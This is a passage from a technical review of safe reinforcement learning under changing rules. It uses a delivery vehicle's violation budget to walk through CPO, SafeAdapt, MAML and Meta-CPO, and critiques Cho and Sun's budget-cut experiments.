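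The most recent attempt to fix it works on tasks that resemble a speed limit, because the robots incur costs for moving too fast. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recalculate the multiplier from each batch of experience instead of adjusting the previous value. Their rule also starts to penalise before average costs reach the budget. If every run had the same cost, the penalty would begin at half the budget. They recorded how often average costs exceeded the limit during training:

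| Simulated robot | Ordinary multiplier method | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 38.7% of updates | 6.7% of updates |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 41.7% of updates | 13.0% of updates |

The Ant robot earned almost as much reward with the new rule as without it, with final averages of 3,200 and 3,206. These runs kept the limit at 25 throughout, so they do not show how either method would respond to a sudden cut in the limit.

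### What a full training run costs

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues trained their two simpler robots for 10 million steps each and the four-legged one for 100 million. If a delivery vehicle made one decision per second, 10 million steps would take 116 days of non-stop driving, and 100 million would take more than three years. In a simulator, the same steps would require only computing time.

Training also produces violations. Ray and colleagues allowed 25 unsafe steps in each episode of 1,000, so a run that stayed exactly at this limit would include 250,000 unsafe steps out of 10 million. They point out that agents that do not store and reuse old experience have to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. On a real street, each unsafe step could be an offence.

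Retraining produces a policy for only one budget. Stooke and colleagues used separate runs for their four cost limits. One of their runs on the button-pressing task lasted 40 million steps, so four of that length would take 160 million. A company that operates in several cities with different limits would need a policy for each, as would one that wanted policies ready for every likely outcome of a pending vote.

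The training settings may need adjusting too. Stooke and colleagues show that multiplying all rewards by ten, with the costs unchanged, also multiplies the correct penalty by ten. With the old settings, the penalty then responds too slowly. A delivery company could have this problem if its prices rose, even if its speeding budget stayed the same. They solve it by automatically rescaling the cost term so that reward and cost have comparable influence on each update. With this change, learning was nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

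Finally, someone has to test the new policy, because tests of the old one don't show how the vehicle will behave now. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the vehicle speeds on fewer than one shift in a hundred. If shifts are independent, the operator needs about 300 test shifts in a row without a violation. For one shift in a thousand, it needs about 3,000. If the permit covers only one version of the software, the operator would also have to wait for a new approval.

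### Losing old safe behavior

Retraining can also undo what the old policy did correctly. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) demonstrated this with Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding holes in the ice. They trained agents to cross one map safely, then continued training on a second map with holes in different places. Back on the first map, the agents avoided unsafe moves in only 10 percent of episodes on average. Elastic weight consolidation, an established remedy, raised this figure to 60 percent by discouraging changes to parameters that mattered for the earlier task.

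Testing may not reveal the loss of safety. In the second environment, agents collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones. After further training, every test episode on the original task was still safe. However, the agents would have made a dangerous move in about 7 percent of the situations where one was possible. They did not encounter those particular situations during the test.

Changing only the budget should cause less forgetting than changing the map. The risk of forgetting is greater for rules that engineers leave out of the retraining. For example, a vehicle that has learned to avoid the street outside a school could start using it again while learning a tighter limit on speeding, if the retraining records only speeding as a cost.

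SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues' method, rules out such losses in advance. It requires a list of every state where some action could lead to danger, and the safe actions in each. It starts from a policy that already chooses safe actions in all these states and calculates how far each parameter can move in either direction so that no combination of changes within these limits leads to an unsafe choice. The limits form a box around the old policy's parameters. Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that after every update the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to its edge.

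To certify the box, the method adds up the probabilities of the safe actions in each listed state. If three actions are safe and one is not, the safe ones must have a combined probability above 3/4. At least one of them then has a probability above 1/4, and the unsafe action has less than 1/4, so an agent that always takes its most probable action will choose a safe one. The method checks this condition for the whole box at once by calculating guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's outputs.

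With SafeAdapt, all ten agents in the main Frozen Lake experiment stayed completely safe on the first map and reached the goal on the second every time. In the apple task, SafeAdapt matched the reward of unrestricted training. On the largest map, an 8-by-8 grid, its agents did slightly worse on the new task than the unrestricted agents.

The guarantee applies only when the numbers of states and actions are finite, but a real vehicle's speed and position vary continuously. It also requires the agent to always take its most probable action, which rules out the random mixtures of actions often needed under a budget. The box is not guaranteed to contain a good policy for the new task, and it may be very small for larger networks.

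When the law changes, SafeAdapt's more serious limitation is that it preserves compliance with the old rule but does not secure compliance with the new one. It treats every unsafe action as forbidden, so it cannot represent a budget of four violations a day or a cut in that budget to one. If a city bans something the old policy does, SafeAdapt cannot build a box for the new ban, because it has to start from a policy that already complies. It would be better suited to protecting the rules that have not changed, such as the school street closure, while another method adapts the vehicle to a new speeding budget.

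### When retraining is cheap

The training runs above started from scratch. An operator facing a modest change would normally start from the old policy, which can already drive and navigate the streets. In the two-parameter example, cutting the budget from 9 to 8.5 takes one CPO step, and the reward rises. Cutting it to 5 takes four. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps of experience for each update of their simpler robots. At that rate, four updates would use 120,000 steps and the 23 multiplier updates in the delivery example would use 690,000, compared with 10 million for a full run. These update counts come from invented examples with unrealistically simple agents, so they show why continuing from the old policy can take less experience than retraining, but not how much less it would take in practice.

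Most of the saving comes from reusing the policy rather than the multiplier. In the delivery example, starting from λ = 0 instead of 0.75 raises the total excess from 25 violations to 40, but adds only about three updates. Engineers could also start with a very high penalty and let it come down. Achiam and colleagues tried this on their simplest robot, with an initial multiplier of 1,000. The robot stayed within the limit, but its reward could drop substantially. They also warn that a high starting penalty offers no lasting protection, because the agent may later discover a higher-reward behavior faster than the lowered multiplier can adjust. Something similar happened with their four-legged robot, which met its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training.

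Ray and colleagues accept that unsafe exploration in a good simulator is usually not a concern, because violations there harm no one. But they expected simulators to fall short when an agent has to interact with people, such as a vehicle in traffic. Simulator error matters most when the new policy uses its whole budget. If real pedestrians and drivers cause 20 percent more violations than simulated ones, a policy that averages exactly the permitted 1 a day in simulation will average 1.2 in real traffic. The operator would therefore have to train for a budget below the legal one.

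An operator with a policy like C can also comply during retraining by mixing that policy with the old one, as before. An operator with a safe fallback, a good simulator and plenty of notice therefore has the least reason to use a faster method.

Ray and colleagues left the question of how quickly agents can adapt to changed safety requirements for future research. They suggested training an agent on one Safety Gym task and then moving it to a version with more hazards. Cho and Sun share the concern that a policy trained for one fixed task is likely to break the limits in another. Ordinary retraining starts from parameters that were trained for the old rule, not for ease of adaptation. Meta-CPO trains the starting parameters so that a few CPO steps will be enough when the task changes.

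## How does Meta-CPO work?

Meta-CPO combines the CPO steps from the previous section with model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced MAML, without a violation budget, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. It trains parameters so that a few more training steps can adapt them to a new task.

### Learning a starting point

MAML trains on many tasks at once, each with its own surroundings and reward. An inner loop copies the shared starting parameters θ and adapts each copy to one task. An outer loop then changes θ so that the copies perform better after adapting. If L_i is the loss on task i (for an agent, the negative of its reward) and α is the step size, one inner step is

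θ_i′ = θ − α∇L_i(θ)

and the outer loop looks for the θ that minimises the sum of the losses L_i(θ_i′).

This θ can be far from the best compromise between the tasks. Suppose a delivery company works in two cities and a single parameter θ controls how its vehicles drive. The loss is ½θ² in city A and 2(θ − 10)² in city B, so the best settings are 0 and 10. Training one policy for both cities without adaptation gives θ = 8, while MAML with one inner step of size α = 0.2 gives θ = 2.

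| Starting point | Total loss before adapting | After one step in A | After one step in B | Total loss after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one policy for both) | 40 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 20.8 |
| 2 (MAML) | 130 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |

One step covers four fifths of the distance to the best setting in city B, where the loss is steep, but only a fifth in city A. MAML therefore starts near A's best setting, although this makes the vehicle perform much worse before it adapts.

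The outer loop must compute how the end of an inner step depends on its start. Moving the start by 1 moves the end by 0.8 in city A and by 0.2 in city B. Because the inner step already uses a gradient, these factors involve second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large network. Setting both factors to 1 avoids that computation, but here it leads to θ = 5 and a loss of 10 after adapting. When Finn and colleagues tried this first-order shortcut on image classification, accuracy fell very little, from 48.7 to 48.1 percent with one example per class, and the network computation ran about 33 percent faster.

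A reinforcement-learning agent also has to collect new experience for every inner step, because each step needs data from the current policy. Finn and colleagues trained simulated robots to run at different speeds and in different directions. The robots then performed well at a new speed or in a new direction after two or three inner steps, most of which used 20 runs of 200 time steps each. Robots that had first learned a single policy for all the tasks adapted much more slowly, and in some cases did worse than robots that started from random parameters.

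### The algorithm

Meta-CPO uses CPO steps in both loops. Cho and Sun begin with random parameters θ and repeat this cycle:

1. Sample several tasks. In their experiments there are five, which differ in features such as the number of hazards.
2. For each task, copy θ and take K CPO steps with the copy, where K is also five. Each step involves running the current copy, estimating the inputs to the CPO problem, solving it, and shortening the step if a line search finds that it goes too far.
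3. Estimate how well the adapted policies do on average, in reward (F) and in cost (G).
4. Differentiate F and G with respect to θ.
5. Take one CPO step on θ, using these two derivatives.

In task i, each inner step Δ solves the CPO problem from the previous section with that task's own reward gradient g_i, cost gradient a_i and excess over the budget b_i. The outer step has the same form:

maximise (dF/dθ)ᵀΔ subject to ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ_θ and b_θ + (dG/dθ)ᵀΔ ≤ 0

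If no step can meet the outer budget condition, the algorithm takes a recovery step, as ordinary CPO does.

Strictly, F and G are averages of advantages. An action's reward advantage is how much more reward it brings than the policy would normally earn from the same state, and its cost advantage is defined the same way for cost. Cho and Sun require G ≤ 0, which read literally means only that cost must not rise. The budget has to enter through b_θ, which they do not define. By analogy with the inner step, b_θ should be the adapted policies' average cost minus the budget.

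Each cycle updates θ once, after 25 inner steps that each require their own experience. At the 30,000 time steps per update that Ray and colleagues used for their simpler Safety Gym robots, a cycle would need 750,000 time steps. The operator runs these in a simulator before the law changes. When a new task arrives, the operator starts from θ and repeats only the inner steps for that task.

Differentiating F in the fourth stage requires the chain rule. If φ¹ to φ⁵ are the parameters after each inner step, then

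dF/dθ = the average over tasks of (dφ¹/dθ) · (dφ²/dφ¹) · … · (dφ⁵/dφ⁴) · g(φ⁵)

Each factor in parentheses describes how the parameters after one CPO step depend on those before it, as 0.8 and 0.2 did in the two cities. For a neural network, each factor is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter.

### Differentiating a step that has a budget

For MAML, these factors follow from the formula for the inner step. A CPO step is harder to differentiate because it is the solution of a constrained optimisation problem, which a solver normally finds by repeated approximation. We could record every solver operation and differentiate through them all, but Amos and Kolter (2017) warn in *OptNet* that this makes the network substantially larger. Solvers for constrained problems also often move a proposed point back into the allowed region, which can be difficult to differentiate.

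Differentiable convex optimization calculates how the solution of a convex problem changes when its inputs change. It needs only the solution, so it works with any solver. Every solution satisfies a set of equations called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. If an input changes slightly, the new solution must satisfy them too, and this determines how far the solution moves.

The two-parameter vehicle from the previous section shows the calculation. The first parameter controls speed and the second the choice of route, with g = (1, 1), a = (1, 0) and a trust region of radius 1. Let the vehicle commit half a violation a day too many, so that b = 0.5. CPO looks for the step (x, y) with the largest x + y, subject to x² + y² ≤ 1 and b + x ≤ 0. Both limits bind at the solution:

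x = −b and x² + y² = 1

The step is therefore (−b, √(1 − b²)) = (−0.5, 0.866). If b rises by a small amount db, the first equation gives dx = −db. Differentiating the second gives x·dx + y·dy = 0, so dy = −0.577·db. The derivative of the step with respect to b is (−1, −0.577). If the regulator lowers the budget by 0.01, b rises by 0.01 and the derivative predicts a new step of (−0.51, 0.8603). The exact answer is (−0.51, 0.8602).

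The two components add up to a drop of 1.577 in predicted reward for each unit of b. This is the implied penalty of 1.58 listed in the previous section for the same step. It is also the multiplier on the budget in the KKT conditions, so a solver that returns multipliers provides it without extra computation.

With thousands of parameters, differentiating the conditions produces a large system of linear equations, which a computer solves. Amos and Kolter derived this system for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A CPO step has a linear objective and a quadratic constraint, the trust region. Cho and Sun therefore use CVXPYlayers, software that Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, released for a wider class of problems. It translates the problem into a standard form called a cone program, solves and differentiates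 that, and translates the results back. (Cho and Sun print Amos and Kolter's equations as background, with a row of zeros that would make the system unsolvable. This looks like a misprint.)

The derivative describes only small changes, during which the same limits continue to bind. In the vehicle example it varies a great deal with b:

| Excess over budget, b | Step | Derivative with respect to b |
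|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) |
| −0.5 | (0.50, 0.87) | (−1, 0.58) |
| 0.5 | (−0.50, 0.87) | (−1, −0.58) |
| 0.9 | (−0.90, 0.44) | (−1, −2.06) |
| 2 | (−1, 0), a recovery step | (0, 0) |

A slightly different budget would not affect the vehicle's step at b = −1, where it has budget to spare, or at b = 2, where it is so far over the limit that it can only slow down as much as the trust region allows. Just below b = 1 the derivative becomes very large, so a small error in the estimated number of violations can change the result considerably. The step has no derivative at b = −0.71 or b = 1, where the set of binding limits changes. When the linear system has no unique solution, as can happen there, the software of Agrawal and colleagues returns a least-squares approximation.

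### How the budget changes the starting point

The derivative with respect to b matters in the outer loop because b depends on the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy drives faster, with a speed parameter 0.01 higher. The vehicle then commits 0.01 more violations a day, so b rises by 0.01 and the CPO step slows the vehicle by an extra 0.01. Its final speed does not change, but the step has less of its allowed length left for improving the route, so the route parameter ends 0.0058 lower. By contrast, raising the route parameter at the start raises it by the same amount at the end.

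If g and a are the same everywhere, the derivative of the adapted policy's reward with respect to the start is therefore (−0.577, 1). The first-order shortcut would instead use the gradient at the adapted policy, (1, 1). An outer step based on the shortcut would leave the starting speed unchanged, because the budget condition blocks an increase. Using the full derivative lowers the starting speed, so the next adaptation can use less of its step to slow down.

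The example supports differentiating through the budget, although it has only one task and one inner step. Cho and Sun did not test a first-order version of Meta-CPO, so it is unclear how much the full derivative contributes to their results.

### Where a new law enters

A changed budget changes the inner steps through b. If the vehicle commits 9 violations a day and the regulator cuts the budget from 9 to 8.5, b rises from 0 to 0.5 and the step changes from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.866). The other inputs stay the same because they depend on the policy and the streets. An operator that has recent data from the starting policy can calculate the first step under the new law without any more driving. Each later step needs experience from the updated policy.

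The starting point θ is less well prepared for a change in budget. Cho and Sun's algorithm takes h as a fixed input, while the layout varies from task to task, so the outer loop trains θ to adapt well to new layouts under one budget. An operator that expected its quota to change could draw a different h for each training task. The inner steps would need no other change because they calculate b separately for each task. On a web page about the method, Cho and Sun claim adaptation only to unseen tasks that are "in-distributional", meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. That claim would not cover a budget far below any that the agent met in training.

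These equations have no separate term for a fine, so engineers have to write a changed fine into the reward, as Achiam and colleagues did when they compared CPO with fixed penalties. The reward R becomes R − λC, and g becomes g − λa. In the vehicle example, a penalty of λ = 1 turns g into (0, 1), and λ = 1.5 turns it into (−0.5, 1). At λ = 1.577, an agent without a budget constraint takes the step (−0.5, 0.866), the same step it takes with no fine and b = 0.5. The operator can also recalculate this first step from old data if it recorded reward and cost separately.

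A company that faces only a fine can train the starting point with ordinary MAML instead of Meta-CPO, putting the fine in the reward, because without a budget the inner step has no cost condition. Meta-CPO becomes useful when there is also a limit, for example if a permit allows a certain number of offences and each offence carries a fine. A new prohibition requires a second cost, with its own a and b. CPO's step allows several costs, but Cho and Sun's equations for Meta-CPO include only one.

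### Does the policy improve with every update?

Cho and Sun argue that each outer update leaves the meta-policy, the policy with parameters θ, at least as good as before. They start from a known result about trust regions, which says that a policy update raises reward by at least the predicted gain minus an error term, and the error term shrinks with the size of the update. If the inner steps are small enough, the adapted policies therefore improve on average. The argument then needs a link from the adapted policies back to the meta-policy:

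J(θ_new) ≥ the average of J(φ_i) over the tasks

Cho and Sun say this is true as long as the inner steps stay within the meta-policy's trust region. They conclude that the meta-policy's reward never falls from one update to the next, and they apply the same reasoning to cost.

The inequality requires one policy to do at least as well across all the tasks as a set of policies that have each adapted to one of them. If it held, an operator would on average gain nothing by adapting. Finn and colleagues' running robots are a counterexample. Some tasks reward running forward and others running backward, and the robot is not told which. If the two kinds are equally common, a robot that always runs forward gains nothing in half of its tasks, while robots that have adapted can earn reward in all of them. In the two-city example, the MAML starting point has a loss of 130 before adaptation and 6.4 after.

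In addition, the outer loop is meant to improve performance after adaptation, which F measures, rather than to steadily improve the meta-policy itself. In the two-city example, moving the start from 8 to 2 is correct by that measure, even though it more than triples the loss before adaptation. A guarantee about the adapted policy would be more useful, and *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) provides one for a later method. It proves that the adapted policy earns at least as much as the meta-policy and stays within the budget, provided that the meta-policy is within the budget and the algorithm's settings are suitable.

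The outer budget condition has a different weakness, because G is an average over tasks. Suppose five cities each allow 5 violations a day, and the adapted policies commit 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9. The average is 5, so the condition holds, even though violations in the fifth city are nearly twice its limit. Cho and Sun describe the outer step as finding the intersection of the tasks' constraint sets, which would be the policies that meet every budget, but a limit on the average is weaker. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, accordingly class Meta-CPO as a method whose meta-policy satisfies the constraints in expectation. Xu and Zhu instead impose the constraint on every task.

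For an operator in the fifth city, this matters mostly at the start of adaptation. The inner steps use that city's own budget, so they will reduce its violations. But this may take several recovery steps, and Ni and Kamgarpour point out that Cho and Sun do not address the safety of the policies the agent uses in the meantime.

### The change of metric

The experiments also depart from the algorithm as written. The trust region is meant to limit changes in the policy's action probabilities, which CPO measures using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The matrix H comes from this divergence. Cho and Sun replaced the KL divergence with Euclidean distance, which limits changes in the parameters themselves, because CVXPYlayers could not handle large numbers of parameters.

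In the vehicle example, H is the identity matrix, so the two measures agree. Suppose instead that the speed parameter strongly affects the vehicle's actions and has an entry of 100 in H, while the route parameter's entry is still 1. The Euclidean limit still allows the step (−0.5, 0.866), but ½ΔᵀHΔ is now about 26 times the limit δ. The estimates in g and a may be badly wrong after such a large change in behavior. CPO's line search can then shorten the step but not change its direction.

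Replacing the KL limit with a Euclidean one also weakens the theory. The bound of Achiam and colleagues on how far a step can exceed the budget assumes that the KL divergence is at most δ, which a Euclidean limit does not ensure. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a relative of CPO whose provable guarantees likewise rely on a projection in KL divergence. Cho and Sun acknowledge that the replacement can compromise the guaranteed improvement. They take several inner steps per task to compensate, which may well help in practice but does not restore the bound.

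Ordinary CPO only needs to multiply H by certain vectors, which it can do without storing the matrix, but CVXPYlayers requires the whole problem in explicit form. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a quadratic expression such as ΔᵀHΔ has to be rewritten using the square root of H when H changes from step to step. Cho and Sun's policies are small, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and roughly 1,500 to 2,500 parameters, depending on the task. Even so, H would have between 2 and 6 million entries, and the software would need a new square root for each of the 25 inner steps in a cycle.

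Part of this obstacle has since become smaller. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (2025) notes that CVXPYlayers computed derivatives only on the central processor, so networks training on a graphics processor (GPU) had to move data back and forth at every iteration. The CVXPY project, which maintains the software, says version 1.0 can keep the data on the GPU. Newer solvers are also much faster. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) reports 36 milliseconds to solve and differentiate a cone program with 1,000 variables, compared with 594 for CVXPYlayers. At those speeds, 25 inner steps would take about 1 second instead of 15. However, the test problems were investment portfolios, and Meta-CPO would still need to compute H and its square root.

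A general solver may not be necessary. Achiam and colleagues give an explicit formula for the CPO step when there is only one cost, as in Cho and Sun's equations, and engineers could try to differentiate that formula directly. Xu and Zhu chose a different inner step, whose solution has a closed form apart from the multipliers. They report up to 70 percent faster training and 50 percent faster testing in a comparison that included Meta-CPO.

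## Did Meta-CPO adapt to a tighter budget in its tests?

Cho and Sun report that Meta-CPO adapted to a tighter budget. In one of three simulated tasks, they trained an agent with a budget of 10 and tested it with a budget of 5. The adapted agent met the lower budget, while agents trained by other methods became unstable or failed. But they also changed the task's layout, and they plotted the outcome without stating the final cost or the number of updates. This makes it hard to tell how well the agent adapted to the budget itself.

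### The three tasks

The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In Point-Circle, a simple robot earns reward for running in a circle but has to stay inside a safe region. Car-Circle-Hazard uses a robot with two separately driven wheels and adds hazards that it must avoid. In Point-Button, the simple robot earns reward for touching one active button and must avoid hazards and the other buttons. The robots can drive through walls and hazards, but the simulator records a cost when they do.

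Cho and Sun generated each layout by drawing numbers at random, from one set of ranges for training and another for testing:

| Task | What varies | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle radius | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Point-Circle | Wall distance as a share of the radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Circle radius | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Wall distance as a share of the radius | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 |
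| Car-Circle-Hazard | Number of hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Budget h | 10 | 5 |
| Point-Button | Buttons and hazards | 3–6 of each | 6–10 of each |
| Point-Button | Range within which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 |

The training and test ranges overlap only at single values, such as seven hazards, and the circle radii do not overlap at all. Cho and Sun claim a guarantee only for tasks from the training distribution, so these tests go beyond it. Good results here would count in Meta-CPO's favor.

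The test layouts are not obviously harder. The walls are closer relative to the size of the circle. If they are two parallel lines on either side of the center, 45 to 54 percent of the circle lies between them in training and 37 to 45 percent in testing. But the hazards may be more spread out. In Point-Button, taking the middle of each range, the number of objects rises by 78 percent but the area where they appear more than doubles, so objects are about a sixth less dense. In Car-Circle-Hazard, the number of hazards nearly doubles, but Cho and Sun do not give the area they occupy. If that area grows with the circle, the hazards are about a quarter less dense than in training.

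### How they trained and compared the agents

Cho and Sun trained every method with three random seeds. They write that policy networks twice the size of theirs, with layers of 64 and 32 units, would also be feasible but would need more computation.

Cho and Sun compared Meta-CPO with three other algorithms. The first, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), is the algorithm that CPO extends, and it takes similar steps without a constraint on cost. The second, Meta-TRPO, uses TRPO in both the inner and outer loops, and the third is CPO without meta-learning. They report that TRPO earned high rewards with many violations, CPO was unstable in testing, and meta-learning did better than ordinary training throughout.

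The comparisons with TRPO and Meta-TRPO reveal little about a changed budget, because neither method has a budget in its objective. Cutting the budget from 10 to 5 does not affect what they learn, and they would be expected to exceed either limit whenever breaking the rule increases reward. Of these comparison methods, only CPO received the new budget and could have responded to it.

### The cut from 10 to 5

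Cho and Sun write that the agent trained at h = 10 "seamlessly transfers its knowledge" to the tighter limit, but they do not say how many updates this took. Their pseudocode ends with the trained starting point and marks the test phase as "not shown". They call the adaptation few-shot, meaning that it uses very little experience from the new task. Since training used five local updates per task, five is a reasonable guess for the tests as well. The number cannot be read from the plots, because the horizontal axis is training iterations and the caption does not specify whether the test costs come from before, during or after the local updates.

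The paper also does not report the highest cost during adaptation. If the starting policy still used the whole budget of 10 in the new layouts, that cost must have exceeded the tighter budget of 5, because the first local update needs experience from the starting policy. If five updates then lowered the cost evenly from 10 to 5, only the final policy would comply. The outer loop does not hold the starting policy to the budget, however, so its cost could have been well below or above 10, and the actual path could have been better or worse than this.

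Adapting well also means earning a high reward within the budget, since a car that stands still can meet any budget if it does not start on a hazard. Cho and Sun do not compare the agent's reward with the best possible reward at h = 5 in the same layouts, which would be necessary to show that it adapted well. They could do this, for instance, by training CPO on each test task until it stopped improving.

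Three random seeds are also very few for judging whether an average is below a limit. The plots show one standard error around the mean, but with three runs, a 95 percent confidence interval is about 4.3 times as wide if the results are roughly normally distributed. For example, if the average cost were 4 and the standard error 0.5, the error bar would end at 4.5, below the limit, but the 95 percent interval would extend from about 1.85 to 6.15.

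Individual layouts can also exceed the limit even when the average is below it. In their later experiments, Xu and Zhu plotted the highest cost across all test tasks, which would show such failures. An operator with a separate quota in each city would need this measure.

### Missing settings

A cost of 5 is hard to interpret because Cho and Sun define total cost with a discount factor but do not state its value, the length of an episode or whether the plotted cost is discounted. If the discount factor were 0.99 and unsafe steps were spread evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps, a discounted cost of 5 would correspond to about 50 unsafe steps, instead of 5 without discounting.

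The guide to Cho and Sun's (2024) published code for *Meta-Constrained Policy Optimization (Meta-CPO) for Safe and Fast Adaptation for Nonstationary Domains* does not fill these gaps. They tell users to run the program with "appropriate hyperparameter settings" but list none. They describe three task levels: a fixed layout for measuring training performance, random layouts for training, and a further set for testing. They do not explain how to change the budget between training and testing. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to work out the settings from the code.

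Another version of the guide, *Meta CPO*, notes that the solver may stop with an error because a CPO step sometimes has no solution. The algorithm is supposed to take a recovery step when this happens. A budget cut could make the problem more common. A policy with a cost of 10 under a budget of 5 is likely to need several recovery steps, unless the trust region is large enough for one step to remove the whole excess. Cho and Sun do not report how many of their test updates were recovery steps.

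### Budget or layout?

The delivery company might train its vehicle in several cities with a budget of 10 violations and then send it to a new city with a budget of 5. If the new city has slower traffic and fewer open roads, the old policy might commit only 4 violations, so the vehicle would meet the new limit without adapting to it. If the new city has many fast roads, the old policy might commit 16, and the vehicle would have to remove 11 violations, more than twice the cut in its budget.

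The same ambiguity affects Car-Circle-Hazard. Cho and Sun report results for the training layouts at h = 10 and for the test layouts at h = 5. Running the test layouts at h = 10 would show how much of the change in cost and reward came from the layout. Running the training layouts at h = 5 would show how the agent responds when only the budget changes, as when a city cuts an operator's quota but leaves the streets alone. Both experiments could reuse the starting point that Cho and Sun had already trained.

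CPO failed the same test, which is some evidence that the new layouts did not make compliance easy. But CPO is a weak baseline because it had often missed the cost limit in Safety Gym, and Cho and Sun did not test the multiplier methods that had come close to that limit. They used another programmer's public code for CPO and do not say whether it limited steps by KL divergence or, like their own method, by Euclidean distance. Some of the difference between CPO and Meta-CPO could come from such details.

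It is also unclear where CPO started in the tests. If it started from random parameters, its poor result shows only that earlier training helps. An operator would more likely continue from a policy that already works. The fairest baseline would be CPO starting from a single policy trained on all the training layouts, which would have the same experience as Meta-CPO but no special preparation for adapting. Without that baseline, the test cannot separate the benefit of meta-learning from the benefit of having seen many layouts.

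Even a clear success at h = 5 might have little to do with the meta-learned starting point, because the budget stayed fixed during training. The inner CPO steps would push any policy with a cost of 10 toward 5. The starting point may make those steps more effective, but this experiment does not measure by how much. It also does not show whether an agent needs new updates at all, because none of the competing agents received the budget as an input.

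Cho and Sun tested a budget cut of only one size. They did not test a raised budget, under which an agent that failed to adapt would stay within the limit but miss out on reward. They did not test a changed fine either, and the result for h = 5 does not carry over to that case, because a fine enters the inner steps through the reward. The costs in all three tasks come from marked areas in a simulator, so a successful cut would be only a first indication that the method works for a halved quota of traffic offences.

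### Replications and later comparisons

No one appears to have published a replication of the cut from 10 to 5. The closest later work is by Xu and Zhu, whose six test environments include Point-Circle, Point-Button and a version of Car-Circle. They claim higher rewards and stricter compliance than existing safe meta-learning methods. Their conference slides include Meta-CPO in a comparison of computing time on Point-Circle and Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, but give no figures for its reward or cost. They also do not specify in their abstract which competitor their largest savings in computing time are measured against. Their theory allows a different budget for each task, but their plots of cost mark only one limit per environment, so Xu and Zhu do not appear to have tested a changed budget.

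Other researchers have left Meta-CPO out of their comparisons. *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* (2025) compares its method with Meta-SRL and variants of two other algorithms, but not with Meta-CPO. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) tried Meta-CPO, Xu and Zhu's method and a third method for *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*. They excluded all three because they could not get satisfactory performance within the simulated experience they allowed, and they suggest that these methods may need too much of it.

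Li and colleagues' tasks are closer to traffic law than Cho and Sun's because the constraint is a speed limit. In one, Half-Cheetah earns reward for running fast in a given direction but must not exceed a speed of 6. In the other, it has to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so the target is above the limit in about half of the tasks. They trained on 100 target speeds and tested on 30 others.

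Li and colleagues' experience is a warning about how much data Meta-CPO needs, but it isn't a failed replication. Half-Cheetah has six motors to control, while Cho and Sun's robots have two controls each, and Cho and Sun themselves report unstable performance on high-dimensional tasks. Li and colleagues publish no scores for the methods they excluded, so readers can't tell how far Meta-CPO fell short or whether more training would have fixed it. They also kept each speed limit the same in training and testing, so even a good result would not have shown whether Meta-CPO can adapt to a new limit.

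## How much does experience with earlier rules help with the next one?

Cho and Sun train Meta-CPO on simulated tasks before the law changes. An operator that has been through several changes can also use the policies it learned under the earlier rules. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such policies into a starting point for the next task and prove a bound on how well the agent then does on average. The bound is tightest when the best policies for successive tasks are close together. A small budget cut may hardly change the best policy, but a fine that rises past a switching point can make an entirely different policy best.

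### Learning from one task after another

Meta-SRL takes tasks one at a time. Within a task, the agent learns by constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. At each step, CRPO estimates the policy's costs. If every cost is within its budget plus a small tolerance, CRPO updates the policy to raise reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to lower one of the costs that are too high. After M steps, it returns one of the policies from the reward-raising steps.

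When a task ends, an outer algorithm moves the starting policy toward the policy CRPO has just learned, giving more weight to states that the learned policy visits often. Suppose the delivery vehicle spent 3 percent of its time at a junction under one rule and 1 percent under the next, and its learned policies braked there with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The plain average of these probabilities is 0.6, but the weighted average is 0.75 because three quarters of the visits happened under the earlier rule.

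The visit frequencies are hard to measure because each task's logs come from many successive versions of the policy. Khattar and colleagues estimate them with DualDICE, a method that reweights old logs to match the final policy. They also use another algorithm to adjust CRPO's learning rate from task to task.

Meta-SRL looks for a starting policy close to the policies learned earlier, and relies on that closeness to make adaptation fast, whereas Meta-CPO differentiates through the inner updates. Meta-SRL's approach has a practical advantage for operators, who may already have the policies and logs it takes as input.

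### Regret and distance

Regret is the gap between what a learner achieved and what it could have achieved with the best choice in hindsight. Here there are two gaps for each task: the reward that the returned policy falls short of the best policy, and the cost by which it exceeds the budget. If CRPO has exact values for the expected totals that follow each action, both have the same upper bound:

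2D / (αM) + 4αc²|S||A| / (1 − γ)³

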